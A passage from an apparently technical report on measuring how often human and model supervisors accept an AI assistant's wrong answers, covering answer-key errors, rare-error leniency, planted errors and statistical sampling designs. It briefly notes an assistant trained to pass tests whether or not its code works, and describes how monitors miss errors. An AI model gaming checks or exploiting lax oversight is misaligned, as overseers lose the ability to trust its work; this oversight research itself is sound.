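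To calculate the false acceptance rate, a researcher also needs the number of wrong answers the supervisor rejected. If it rejected 30, the 16 errors the reviewers found would give a rate of 16 ÷ 46, or 35%. The capture-recapture estimate of 20 errors would give 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. If both reviewers had missed another 20 subtle errors beyond that estimate, the true rate would be 40 ÷ 70, or 57%.

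## Distortions common to all these designs

Mistakes in the answer key, the difficulty of the questions, how often the answers are wrong, and whether the experimenters planted the errors can all change the measured false acceptance rate, even when the supervisor and assistant stay the same. Some of these effects grow as the assistant improves, so a researcher can easily mistake them for a sign that the assistant has become too capable for its supervisor to check reliably.

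### Mistakes in the answer key

When the key marks a right answer wrong and the supervisor accepts it, the supervisor has made no mistake, but the researcher counts a false acceptance. Write g for the share of answers marked wrong that are really right. F and T are the true rates at which the supervisor accepts wrong and right answers. Then

observed false acceptance rate = (1 − g) × F + g × T

Suppose the supervisor really accepts 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and the key marks 2% of right answers wrong. For every 1,000 answers:

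| | 75% of answers right | 95% right | 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 250 | 50 | 10 |
| Right answers that the key marks wrong | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| g | 5.7% | 28% | 66% |
| Observed false acceptance rate | 24% | 39% | 67% |

The supervisor accepts 20% of the real errors in every column. The observed rate rises because real errors become rarer but mistakes in the answer key do not. A faulty key can therefore produce the same rise as a growing capability gap.

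Errors in the answer key probably can't account for the largest effects. In Zhou and colleagues' grid, one judge accepted 32% of a weak model's errors and 83% of a strong model's. If the judge accepted 98% of right answers, about three quarters of the strong model's answers marked wrong would have to be right for key errors alone to explain the difference.

An error rate of 2% is not high for a published benchmark. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that errors affect 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the source of the exam questions in Bowman and colleagues' study. Some faulty questions are just unclear and don't have a wrong answer key. When the Jais team audited its own Arabic benchmarks, at least two of three judges blamed the answer key for about half of the items the team removed.

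The obvious remedy is to recheck the answers counted as false acceptances. In the 95% column, the key marks 69 answers wrong, and the supervisor accepts 27 of them, of which 17 are actually right. Removing those 17 leaves 10 acceptances out of 52, or 19%, which is close to the true 20%. The recheck can skip the rejected answers because a supervisor who accepts most right answers will have rejected few that the key wrongly marks as wrong. Wang rechecked 300 accepted answers in this way and found that 17 were right.

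A researcher can also look for faulty items before the experiment. Land (2026) does this in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* by analysing the pattern of many models' answers. Item response theory estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, so an item that able models fail and weak ones pass stands out. Of the items that Land's method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land also found that benchmark builders copy labels, including wrong ones, from older datasets, so agreement between two benchmarks is not always independent confirmation that a label is correct.

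The number of label errors an audit finds depends heavily on who does the audit. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a test set of 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies in which people had marked the better reply. The researchers flagged 450 suspicious pairs and asked three models to check them. One model confirmed 191 labelling errors, at least two models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, on one image benchmark, model judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found.

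Audits that start from models' failures also miss items where the answer key is wrong and every model gives the same wrong answer, because those answers are marked correct. The Jais team acknowledges this limitation.

Keys can also mark wrong answers right, especially in programming, where the key is often a set of tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes how researchers extended the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and found solutions that the original tests had wrongly passed. Such mistakes usually make the supervisor look better, because the wrong programs they leave out of the measurement are the subtlest ones. Suppose 100 programs are wrong, but 20 of them pass the benchmark's tests. The supervisor accepts 20% of the 80 that fail and, because its own tests are similar, 80% of the 20 that pass. The true false acceptance rate is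 32%, but the researcher counts only the 80 failures as wrong and reports 20%.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

If the answer key contains only final answers, an answer also counts as right when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022) read a sample of correct final answers from Minerva, an early Google model for mathematics, along with the solutions that led to them. They found faulty reasoning in a small share, more often on hard problems. A supervisor who accepts such a solution gets credit for a correct verdict. That may be harmless if only the final number matters, but not if someone will reuse the method or rely on the proof.

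To measure this, researchers need solutions in which an expert has located the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides several such datasets. One contains arguments about whether a computer program is correct. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, the best model tested identified its flaw 77% of the time, and human experts did so 60% of the time. When an argument reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, the figures fell to 40% for the model and 26% for the experts. Some of that drop may have occurred because experts often disagreed about what counted as the flaw.

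The same datasets show that supervisors can reject a wrong answer without having found the error. On flawed solutions to medical exam questions, one clinician described the actual error only 34% of the time, and the best model did so 80% of the time. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed science solutions from correct ones, but worse at saying what the flaw was. (Another model graded whether each description matched the expert's, which adds some noise.)

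An ordinary false acceptance rate counts every rejection of a wrong answer as a success, even when the supervisor rejected it by luck. A stricter version would count an error as caught only if the supervisor can say what the error is. The difference matters most when the supervisor rejects often, because it will then reject some wrong answers by chance.

### Harder questions

A better assistant fails mainly on harder questions, and its errors may get through more often for that reason alone. Suppose a supervisor accepts 10% of errors on easy questions and 40% on hard ones:

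| | Errors on easy questions | Errors on hard questions | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker assistant | 150 | 100 | 22% |
| Stronger assistant | 10 | 40 | 34% |

The 34% correctly measures what share of the stronger assistant's errors get through, but it is misleading as evidence that those errors are more convincing than the weaker assistant's. To compare how convincing the errors are, a researcher can calculate the acceptance rate at each level of difficulty and average those rates using the same weights for both assistants. Weighting the levels equally gives 25% for both assistants, but half of the stronger assistant's result then depends on ten easy errors.

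Wen and colleagues controlled for difficulty in another way, by comparing answers only on questions that both assistants got wrong. This also removes much of the false trend that a faulty key creates. Suppose the assistants from the first table that are right 75% and 95% of the time answer the same 1,000 questions, the better one gets right everything the other does, and the key is wrong on 20 questions. On the 69 questions where the key marks both assistants wrong, the observed rate rises from 35% to 39%, compared with 24% to 39% without the restriction. But both figures are now far above the true 20%, because questions with a wrong key make up a large share of those that good assistants appear to fail. With this restriction, the change in the rate is therefore more reliable than its level.

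The effect of question difficulty probably depends on the supervisor. In Zhou and colleagues' study, how often the model judges rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty, so adjusting for difficulty would have changed the judges' false acceptance rates little. People who defer to the assistant whenever they don't know the answer would catch errors on easy questions but accept nearly all of them on hard ones.

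### When errors are rare

In many of the experiments with people, about half of the answers were wrong. A good assistant is wrong far less often, and people may check differently when they expect few errors.

The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested people on simulated baggage screening in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. For a supervisor, the target is an error in the assistant's answer, and missing it means accepting the answer.

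*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to say that none was present. This shift in c averaged 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). The difference in d′ averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and its interval included zero. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which is a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use. The true shift may therefore be smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

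The same analysis found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people begin to count borderline cases as members of the rare category. A supervisor who seldom learns whether its judgments were right might therefore become less lenient as errors get rarer, or not change at all.

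Even a perfectly rational supervisor would miss a larger share of rare errors, because checking takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI's drafts, each with at most one error. The chance of missing an error after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The worker knows the error prevalence p and chooses V to minimize the total time spent, including the time it takes to deal with errors that get through. The best choice is

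V = κ × ln(p ÷ p₀), where p₀ = κ ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

If p is below p₀, checking isn't worthwhile. Above that level, the model implies a false acceptance rate of p₀ ÷ p. In Lijo's example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that gets through, so p₀ is 0.85%:

| Error prevalence | Time spent checking | False acceptance rate |
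|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 2% |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 17% |
| 1% | under 1 minute | 85% |

In each row, 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error. But a worker who accepts 85% of errors when 1% of drafts are wrong would have a false acceptance rate of only 2% in a test where half the drafts are wrong. Real people probably adjust less than this. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes earlier research as finding that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

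Lijo also tested how the error rate a model judge expects affects what it catches. A Claude model reviewed 40 short financial briefs containing nine figures each and could look up any figure in the original filings. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 12 of the briefs. The judge caught all 12 when told the true error rate of 30%, but missed nine when told the rate was 3%, a false acceptance rate of 75%.

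The judge missed errors only because it checked less. In the second condition, 29 of the 40 reviews involved no lookups, and whenever the judge looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped, since the judge still missed seven of the 12. This comparison does not test the low-prevalence effect, because the true error rate was the same in both conditions. Lijo varied the true rate in another experiment, but that experiment included no wrong drafts at a rate of 2% and only one at 5%, so it could not show the effect either.

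The judge's behavior suggests that the visual-search finding about d′ may not carry over to supervisors. People in those experiments had to look at every display, while a supervisor can skip the check. A supervisor who skips it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so their discrimination falls along with their strictness.

Evidence is mixed on whether people accept more wrong advice from a more reliable automated system. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose vehicles for 120 missions with help from a recommender. It gave accurate information on 65% of missions for some people and 90% for others. Overall, the two groups rejected wrong recommendations at rates whose difference could have been due to chance. But among people who saw the most detailed account of the recommender's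 calculations, those with the less reliable recommender accepted 24% of its wrong recommendations, while those with the more reliable one accepted 35%. The researchers suggest that these people scrutinized the details less when the recommender was more reliable.

The way an experimenter describes the assistant's accuracy can also change the result. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that erred on one type of sample. People who were told the AI was "20% wrong" made mistakes on 13% of the samples of that type, compared with 20% for people who were told it was "80% correct", which means the same thing, and 29% for people who were told nothing about its accuracy.

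People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, and adding supervisors doesn't solve this problem if they all respond to prevalence in the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this low-prevalence effect in both individual image labellers and the combined judgements of groups. In one condition, where only 10% of images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining their judgements raised the miss rate further.

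If rare errors make people more lenient, a test set in which half the answers are wrong understates how often they accept both right and wrong answers in ordinary work. A supervisor with a d′ of 1.03 might accept 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones in the test, but 90% and 60% in ordinary work. The d′ is more likely than either rate to stay the same, provided the supervisor still checks as carefully. A model judge that sees each answer separately and has no information about how often the assistant errs is not affected, because the rest of the test set cannot influence its verdict.

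A better test hides known errors in ordinary work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe) did this in breast-cancer screening. Clinicians read the same cancer cases during what they took to be normal work, where about 1% of cases were cancers, and in a laboratory session where half were. They missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, according to the summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Other differences between the two settings could have contributed, but the clinicians presumably cared at least as much about patients they believed to be real. The drawback is that a supervisor has to judge about 100 answers to meet one error when 1% of answers are wrong.

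Planting known errors might also keep supervisors alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, known targets followed by feedback reduced misses. The benefit depended on how often the same kind of target had appeared in the probes, so it may not extend to unfamiliar errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting such trials did not work better than having two people read every case.

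### Planted and natural errors

Researchers plant errors because good assistants make too few of their own. Lijo had planned to compare the judge's performance on planted and natural errors, but the model that drafted the briefs made no natural errors in 140 attempts.

Experimenters who plant errors can raise or lower the false acceptance rate considerably by changing how subtle the errors are and what kinds they include. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into real scientific papers, graded from subtle to blatant, and tested how many of them AI reviewers detected. Almost every system found more of the blatant errors, and three of the best systems missed 27% to 43% of the subtle ones. In Lijo's experiment, when the judge could make between one and nine lookups, it caught 89% of the figures taken from another company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error, such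 as figures with transposed digits.

Natural errors can also be unrepresentative. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), a study from OpenAI, used both inserted and natural bugs. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded their changes. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, but only those that earlier reviewers had noticed. Because this excluded bugs that everyone had missed, the natural set probably leaned toward errors that people can find.

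Experimenters can also distort their results by assuming that the planted error is the only one. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave three models a question and source passages with one fact changed. In one case, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games to 35%. An answer that repeated the 35% counted as wrong. The same three models then judged all the answers against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

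The judges accepted 17% of the answers that contained the planted error. They also rejected 19% of the answers that had avoided it, which looked like false alarms. One person then reviewed a sample of the verdicts:

| Apparent result | Reviewed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rejected a right answer | 25 | 22 had a different real error, 2 had the wrong label, 1 was unclear |
| Judge accepted a wrong answer | 9 | 6 were real misses |
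| Judge accepted a right answer | 31 | All were really right |
| Judge rejected a wrong answer | 23 | 21 were really wrong |

In all 25 apparent false alarms, the judges had correctly rejected answers containing errors that nobody had planted. One answer, for example, avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but credited the SEC with an accounting rule that came from a different body. A researcher who trusted the labels would have wrongly concluded that the judges were too strict.

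Selvam and Ghosh chose the cases for the review to cover different kinds of behavior, so the sample does not give an overall rate. Many of the apparent false alarms came from answers that declined to respond or pointed out conflicting evidence, and how strictly "error" is defined matters most for these answers. The finding that six of the apparent misses were real is very rough because there were only nine. Still, the remedy takes little work. Before calculating either acceptance rate, a researcher can have someone read a random sample of the supposedly right answers that the supervisor rejected.

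Planted errors seem more likely to understate false acceptance than to overstate it. Jones and colleagues' human advisers were more persuasive when honestly mistaken, and the bugs in Wen and colleagues' study were harder to detect than deliberately bad code. But these comparisons also differ in other ways, and an expert may be able to plant errors harder to find than a model's own.

In the FindTheFlaws datasets, the best models located 80% of the natural errors in medical solutions, 69% of the errors that experts wrote into science solutions and 87% of the errors that models wrote into mathematics solutions. The subjects and questions differ, so these figures don't show which source produces the most subtle errors. A fair test would collect natural errors and plant others of the same type in correct answers to similar questions. If supervisors accepted both at about the same rate, experimenters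 could use planted errors more confidently.

### Tasks without an answer key

Some of the work that developers most want to delegate has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs, using expert labels in place of the truth. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is only about two standard errors above guessing.

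Agreement with experts is not the same as accuracy. If the experts are right with probability h, the judge is right with probability j, and their mistakes are independent, then

agreement = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j)

If the experts were right 85% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with them on 85% of pairs, and a judge that agreed on 60% would be right on about 64%. The 64% figure assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the experts' mistakes, which is unlikely. A judge that had learned to imitate the experts, including their mistakes, could reach 100% agreement and still be right only 85% of the time. Nobody could tell from the score which of these situations applied. TASTE also measures choices between two proposals, so it doesn't show how often a supervisor would accept a flawed proposal presented alone.

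*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that undetected errors will accumulate in tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much laboratory tests reveal about how an AI system would behave in the real world. Besides the errors that training for human approval encourages, an assistant may make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers might not think to look for that mistake, even though it is easy to fix.

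In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists accepted for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, until experiments and a better theory ruled it out. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety can't rely on such correction, because the mistake may come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. Errors can also arise even when each result is sound. If ten studies share an assumption and a reviewer treats them as independent, the reviewer will be too confident in the combined conclusion, and checking each study separately would not reveal the problem.

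This argument is mainly about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of the errors in current models' research are still fairly easy to catch. It is unknown how far false acceptance rates from mathematics or programming apply to open-ended research, and finding out would require a trusted standard for the research itself.

Planting errors partly makes up for the lack of an answer key. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the experimenters knew which errors they had added, so they didn't need to know whether each paper was correct overall. The same method could measure how often supervisors accept research proposals with known flaws. But people can only plant flaws they can think of, and Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about errors that human reviewers would not recognize.

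## Getting a precise estimate from few judgements

The main cost of most of these experiments is the supervisor's time, and only the wrong answers help to estimate the false acceptance rate. If the supervisor accepts a share F of n wrong answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(F × (1 − F) ÷ n)

Solving for n gives the number of wrong answers required:

n = 1.96² × F × (1 − F) ÷ margin²

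Estimating a rate of 20% to within 5 points takes 246 wrong answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and the researcher picks answers at random, it takes about 4,920 answers to find 246 wrong ones. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid, judging all 4,920 would cost $86,100, compared with $4,305 for the 246 wrong answers alone.

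The margin formula fails when the supervisor catches every error, because it then gives a margin of zero. A supervisor who accepts wrong answers at a true rate of F catches all of n errors with probability (1 − F)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when F is about 3/n (the *rule of three*). If a supervisor catches 60 errors out of 60, the true rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 wrong answers with no acceptances.

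### Over-sampling wrong answers

A researcher with an answer key can choose what the supervisor sees, for instance 250 wrong answers and 250 right ones. The two acceptance rates need no adjustment, because each comes from only one of the groups. Figures that mix the groups, such as accuracy, do need one. Each answer gets a weight:

weight = group's share of all the assistant's answers ÷ group's share of the sample

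Here are the weights for an assistant that is right 95% of the time and a supervisor who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones:

| | Judged | Accepted | Weight | Accepted, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 250 | 225 | 1.9 | 427.5 |
| Wrong answers | 250 | 150 | 0.1 | 15 |

In the raw sample, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong and accuracy is 65%. Reweighting gives the correct figures for this assistant, 3.4% and 87.5%. Wen and colleagues reweighted their results similarly because they had deliberately balanced right and wrong answers in most of their sample.

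Over-sampling saves the supervisor's time but not the time it takes to grade answers. To find 250 wrong answers from this assistant, someone has to grade about 5,000. That costs little if a program does it, but paying experts to grade could cost more than the judgements it saves. Over-sampling also makes errors common, which may make people stricter than in ordinary work.

### More questions or more people

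Judgements of the same answer tend to agree, so a second judgement adds less information than a judgement of a new answer. Recchia and colleagues fitted a *crossed random-effects model* to the log-odds each person gave to the right answer. This model includes a separate adjustment for every person and every question, and estimates how much each set of adjustments varies. The standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people, so the variance between questions was more than eight times as large.

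If k people judge each answer, and two judgements of the same answer have a correlation of ρ, then

margin = 1.96 × √(F × (1 − F) × [1 + (k − 1) × ρ] ÷ number of judgements)

With a false acceptance rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3 (both invented), this gives:

| Wrong answers | People judging each | Judgements | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | ±4.6 points |
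| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±6.0 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | ±7.7 points |
| 12 | 106 | 1,272 | ±14.4 points |

The last row matches Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, which had 106 participants but only 12 wrong answers. Fifty people who each judged a different wrong answer would give a smaller margin of error, ±12.7 points. The researchers used simulation to choose 106 participants, aiming for a 90% chance of detecting four more correct verdicts out of 48. That was reasonable for comparing overall accuracy, but it did not make the estimate of the false acceptance rate precise.

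The 0.85 probably overstates how much those 12 questions differed from one another. The model had no separate term for whether GPT-4 had answered correctly, so part of the variation between questions must come from that.

The number of people still matters if each one judges many answers. Some people are more lenient than others, and with only a few supervisors, one lenient person can shift the result. If each person judges b wrong answers and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρₚ, the term in square brackets becomes

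1 + (k − 1) × ρ + (b − 1) × ρₚ

Suppose ρₚ is 0.035, which keeps the ratio of variances roughly the same as in Recchia and colleagues' model. With 250 wrong answers and two judgements of each, the margin is ±5.1 points if 50 people share the judging and ±7.0 points if ten people do.

### Comparing two supervisors or two assistants

When the question is which of two supervisors accepts fewer errors, both should judge the same wrong answers. Answers that both accept or both reject don't affect the difference, so the comparison depends only on the rest. If supervisor A alone accepts a share a of the answers and supervisor B alone accepts a share b,

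difference = a − b

margin = 1.96 × √([a + b − (a − b)²] ÷ number of answers)

Suppose supervisors A and B judge the same 250 wrong answers. A accepts 40% and B accepts 30%, with 16% accepted only by A and 6% only by B. The difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of ±5.7 points. If each had judged a separate set of 250, the margin would be ±8.3 points for the same number of judgements.

The same formula works for comparing two assistants on questions that both got wrong. Nobody should see the same question twice, so different people have to judge the two answers to each question. Each person can judge an equal number of answers from each assistant, so that a lenient person raises both acceptance rates by about the same amount.

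### Confidence ratings

A yes-or-no verdict hides whether the supervisor was nearly certain or close to guessing. If supervisors instead rate how likely each answer is to be right, the researcher can calculate both acceptance rates at any cut-off, and can see whether two supervisors differ in discrimination or only in where they draw the line. Ratings also give the AUC directly (how often a right answer is rated above a wrong one, with ties counting half). Under the assumptions behind d′,

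AUC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A d′ of 1.03 corresponds to an AUC of 0.77.

The average rating of wrong answers usually has a smaller margin of error than the false acceptance rate, because ratings in the middle of the scale vary less than verdicts of 0 or 1. But two supervisors with the same average can have different false acceptance rates. If one rates every wrong answer 45% and another rates half of them 0% and half 90%, both average 45%, but with a cut-off at 50% the first accepts none and the second accepts half.

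Payments can spoil the ratings. Wen and colleagues paid programmers $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure", $2 for an incorrect verdict at 75% and $1 for an incorrect one with full confidence. Someone who thinks a program has a 60% chance of being correct would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty, $3.20 by stating 75% and $2 by admitting doubt. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" and warned against reading the ratings as probabilities. A payment that falls with the square of the error, such as

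payment = $5 × [1 − (rating − outcome)²]

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is highest on average when people state what they really believe.

### Letting a cheap judge choose the answers

A model can guess which wrong answers people will accept, and the researcher can use the guesses to spread the judgements more efficiently. Suppose the model guesses "accept" for 40% of a large pool of wrong answers. People would accept 60% of those and 10% of the rest, which makes 30% overall. In *stratified sampling*, the researcher samples each group separately and combines the results:

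estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of the pool × acceptance rate in the group)

With 250 judgements, a simple random sample gives ±5.7 points. Sampling the two groups in proportion to their size gives ±4.8. The most efficient split, known as *Neyman allocation*, makes each group's sample size proportional to its share of the pool times √(F × (1 − F)), where F is the group's acceptance rate. Here that means 130 judgements from the smaller group and 120 from the larger one, which gives ±4.7. Nearly all the gain comes from sorting the answers into groups.

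*Active testing* carries this further by giving each item its own chance of selection. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, proposed it for cases where grading a model's outputs is expensive. A second model, the *surrogate*, estimates how badly the tested model is likely to have done on each item, and items with a higher expected loss are more likely to be drawn. A plain average would then make the tested model look worse than it is. To remove this bias, the researchers give the m-th item they draw the weight

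v = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where N is the size of the pool, M is the number of items they will grade and q is the probability with which they drew this one. If every remaining item was equally likely, v is 1. In a large pool, an item that was twice as likely as average counts about half.

This method suits a developer whose supervisor has accepted thousands of answers that nobody has graded. A model estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, and experts check a larger share of the answers with high estimates. Each checked answer is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of being selected, which gives an estimate of the share of all accepted answers that are wrong.

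Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation active testing needs by putting a few graded examples in the surrogate's prompt and never retraining it. On four text-classification tasks, the typical squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling, which would need about 50% more labels to match it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model ten times its size.

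The method did badly in one case, where a 70-billion-parameter surrogate tested a model of the same size on movie reviews. The researchers traced this to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled, and the problem disappeared once they removed the high-loss items. A strong surrogate presumably gave those reviews a low probability of being drawn, so any that were drawn received a large weight.

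Subtle errors could cause the same trouble without any mistake in the key. If the model assigns a high probability to people rejecting an answer, the researcher will rarely ask them about it. If that answer's chance of selection is a twentieth of the average and a person accepts it, that verdict counts as 20 and moves an estimate based on 250 judgements by 8 percentage points. Giving every answer a minimum chance of selection limits how far one verdict can move the estimate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites an analysis arguing that uniform sampling may do about as well as active sampling.

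### Stopping early

With ordinary statistics, researchers who check the results as they come in and stop as soon as the answer looks clear are more likely to report a false finding. Five evenly spaced looks at the data, each with a 5% risk of a false finding, carry a combined risk of about 14%. Stopping once the margin of error is small enough is also unsafe. If the supervisor accepts 20% of wrong answers, there is an 11% chance that it rejects all of the first ten, and the usual formula then gives a margin of zero. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that the intervals from active testing can fail in the same way when researchers check them repeatedly.

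A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each judgement, that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point. It therefore stays valid whenever the researcher stops. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct one from imaginary bets. Say a developer hopes to show that a supervisor's false acceptance rate is below 30%. The developer starts with $1 and bets on every wrong answer, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 30%. With one choice of stake, each rejection multiplies the money by 1.3 and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.3. If the rate is 30%, the average multiplier is

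70% × 1.3 + 30% × 0.3 = 1

so the developer has no expected gain, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can look after every judgement and rule out 30% once it does. If the true rate is 10%, this typically takes about 26 wrong answers. The full method makes such bets against every possible rate, and the interval consists of the rates that the bets have not yet ruled out.

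Methods that let the researcher stop at any time give wider intervals. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combined a confidence sequence with model judges and asked people more often about items whose human label was hard to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most 385 labels if the researcher fixes the number in advance. Sequential methods are therefore most useful for yes-or-no decisions, where the evidence may become overwhelming early.

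One such decision is whether an update has made a model better, worse or neither. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, found that Neyman allocation can be a poor choice here. It rarely selects items on which the judge is confident, so an unexpected outcome on one of them would get a very large weight, and every bet has to stay small to allow for that. In their tests, a better judge made Neyman allocation more expensive: it used more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time. Their method gives each item a minimum chance of selection that depends on how far the true outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

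The Bayesian alternative in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends data collection at a target precision, but choosing items adaptively can invalidate it.

### Guessing the human verdict

A model's guesses can also help after people have judged a random sample. In the earlier example, the model guessed "accept" for 40% of the pool. Suppose people judge 250 of the wrong answers and accept 30% of them, but the model had guessed "accept" for 44% of those 250. The sample happened to contain too many tempting answers, so 30% is probably a little high.

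*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced under that name, makes the correction:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (guessed rate in rest of pool − guessed rate in sample)

The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 26% here. The estimate is right on average even if the guesses are biased, because any constant bias appears in both guessed rates and cancels. But poor guesses add noise. With 2,500 more wrong answers in the pool, the margin in this example is ±6.0 points, wider than the ±5.7 without guesses. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing λ from the data. The best value here is about 0.45, which gives an estimate of 28.2% and a margin of ±4.9 points. That is close to what stratified sampling achieved with the same guesses, and using them in both ways would not double the gain.

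Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance with the best λ:

variance with guesses = variance without × [1 − r² × N ÷ (N + n)]

Here r is the correlation between guess and verdict, n is the number of answers that people judged, and N is the number of other answers in the pool. As the pool grows, the saving approaches r². In their simulations, a pool 10 to 20 times the size of the judged sample gave most of the benefit.

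Wen and colleagues' rule of accepting any program that passes the two easiest tests gives a realistic value of r, a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts. Squaring that gives 0.35, so a researcher could reach the same precision with about 35% fewer human judgements. Two people's verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63, so even a perfect prediction of the average person's view would reduce the number needed by only 63%.

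The saving is probably smaller for the false acceptance rate, which covers only wrong programs. Every correct program passes the two tests and people accept most correct programs, so part of the 0.59 correlation comes from the difference between correct and wrong programs. In an invented example, half of the programs are correct, and people accept 85% of them. Half of the wrong programs pass the two tests, and people accept 50% of those and 6% of the rest. The correlation across all programs is again 0.59, but among wrong programs it is 0.49, and the saving falls from 35% to 24%.

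Training can reduce r further. If an assistant learns to pass the two tests whether or not its program works, nearly all its wrong programs will pass, and the tests will no longer predict which wrong programs people accept. Researchers therefore need to measure r again for each version of the assistant.

Guesses also help little when acceptances are rare. Chen, Guo and Li planned a study of skin images in which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.83, yet r² was below 0.05, and the number of labels needed fell only from 1,334 to 1,296. The same difficulty would arise with a supervisor who accepts 2% of errors.

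The standard method requires that the guessing model was not trained on the verdicts used in the estimate. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) adapts the method for cases where no other verdicts are available for training, and this version gave narrower confidence intervals than setting aside half of the labels for training.

### Correcting a model judge's figures

Developers often use a model judge in place of an answer key to estimate how often an assistant is right. If they know the judge's two acceptance rates, they can correct the estimate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges. In the notation used here, with A for the share of answers accepted,

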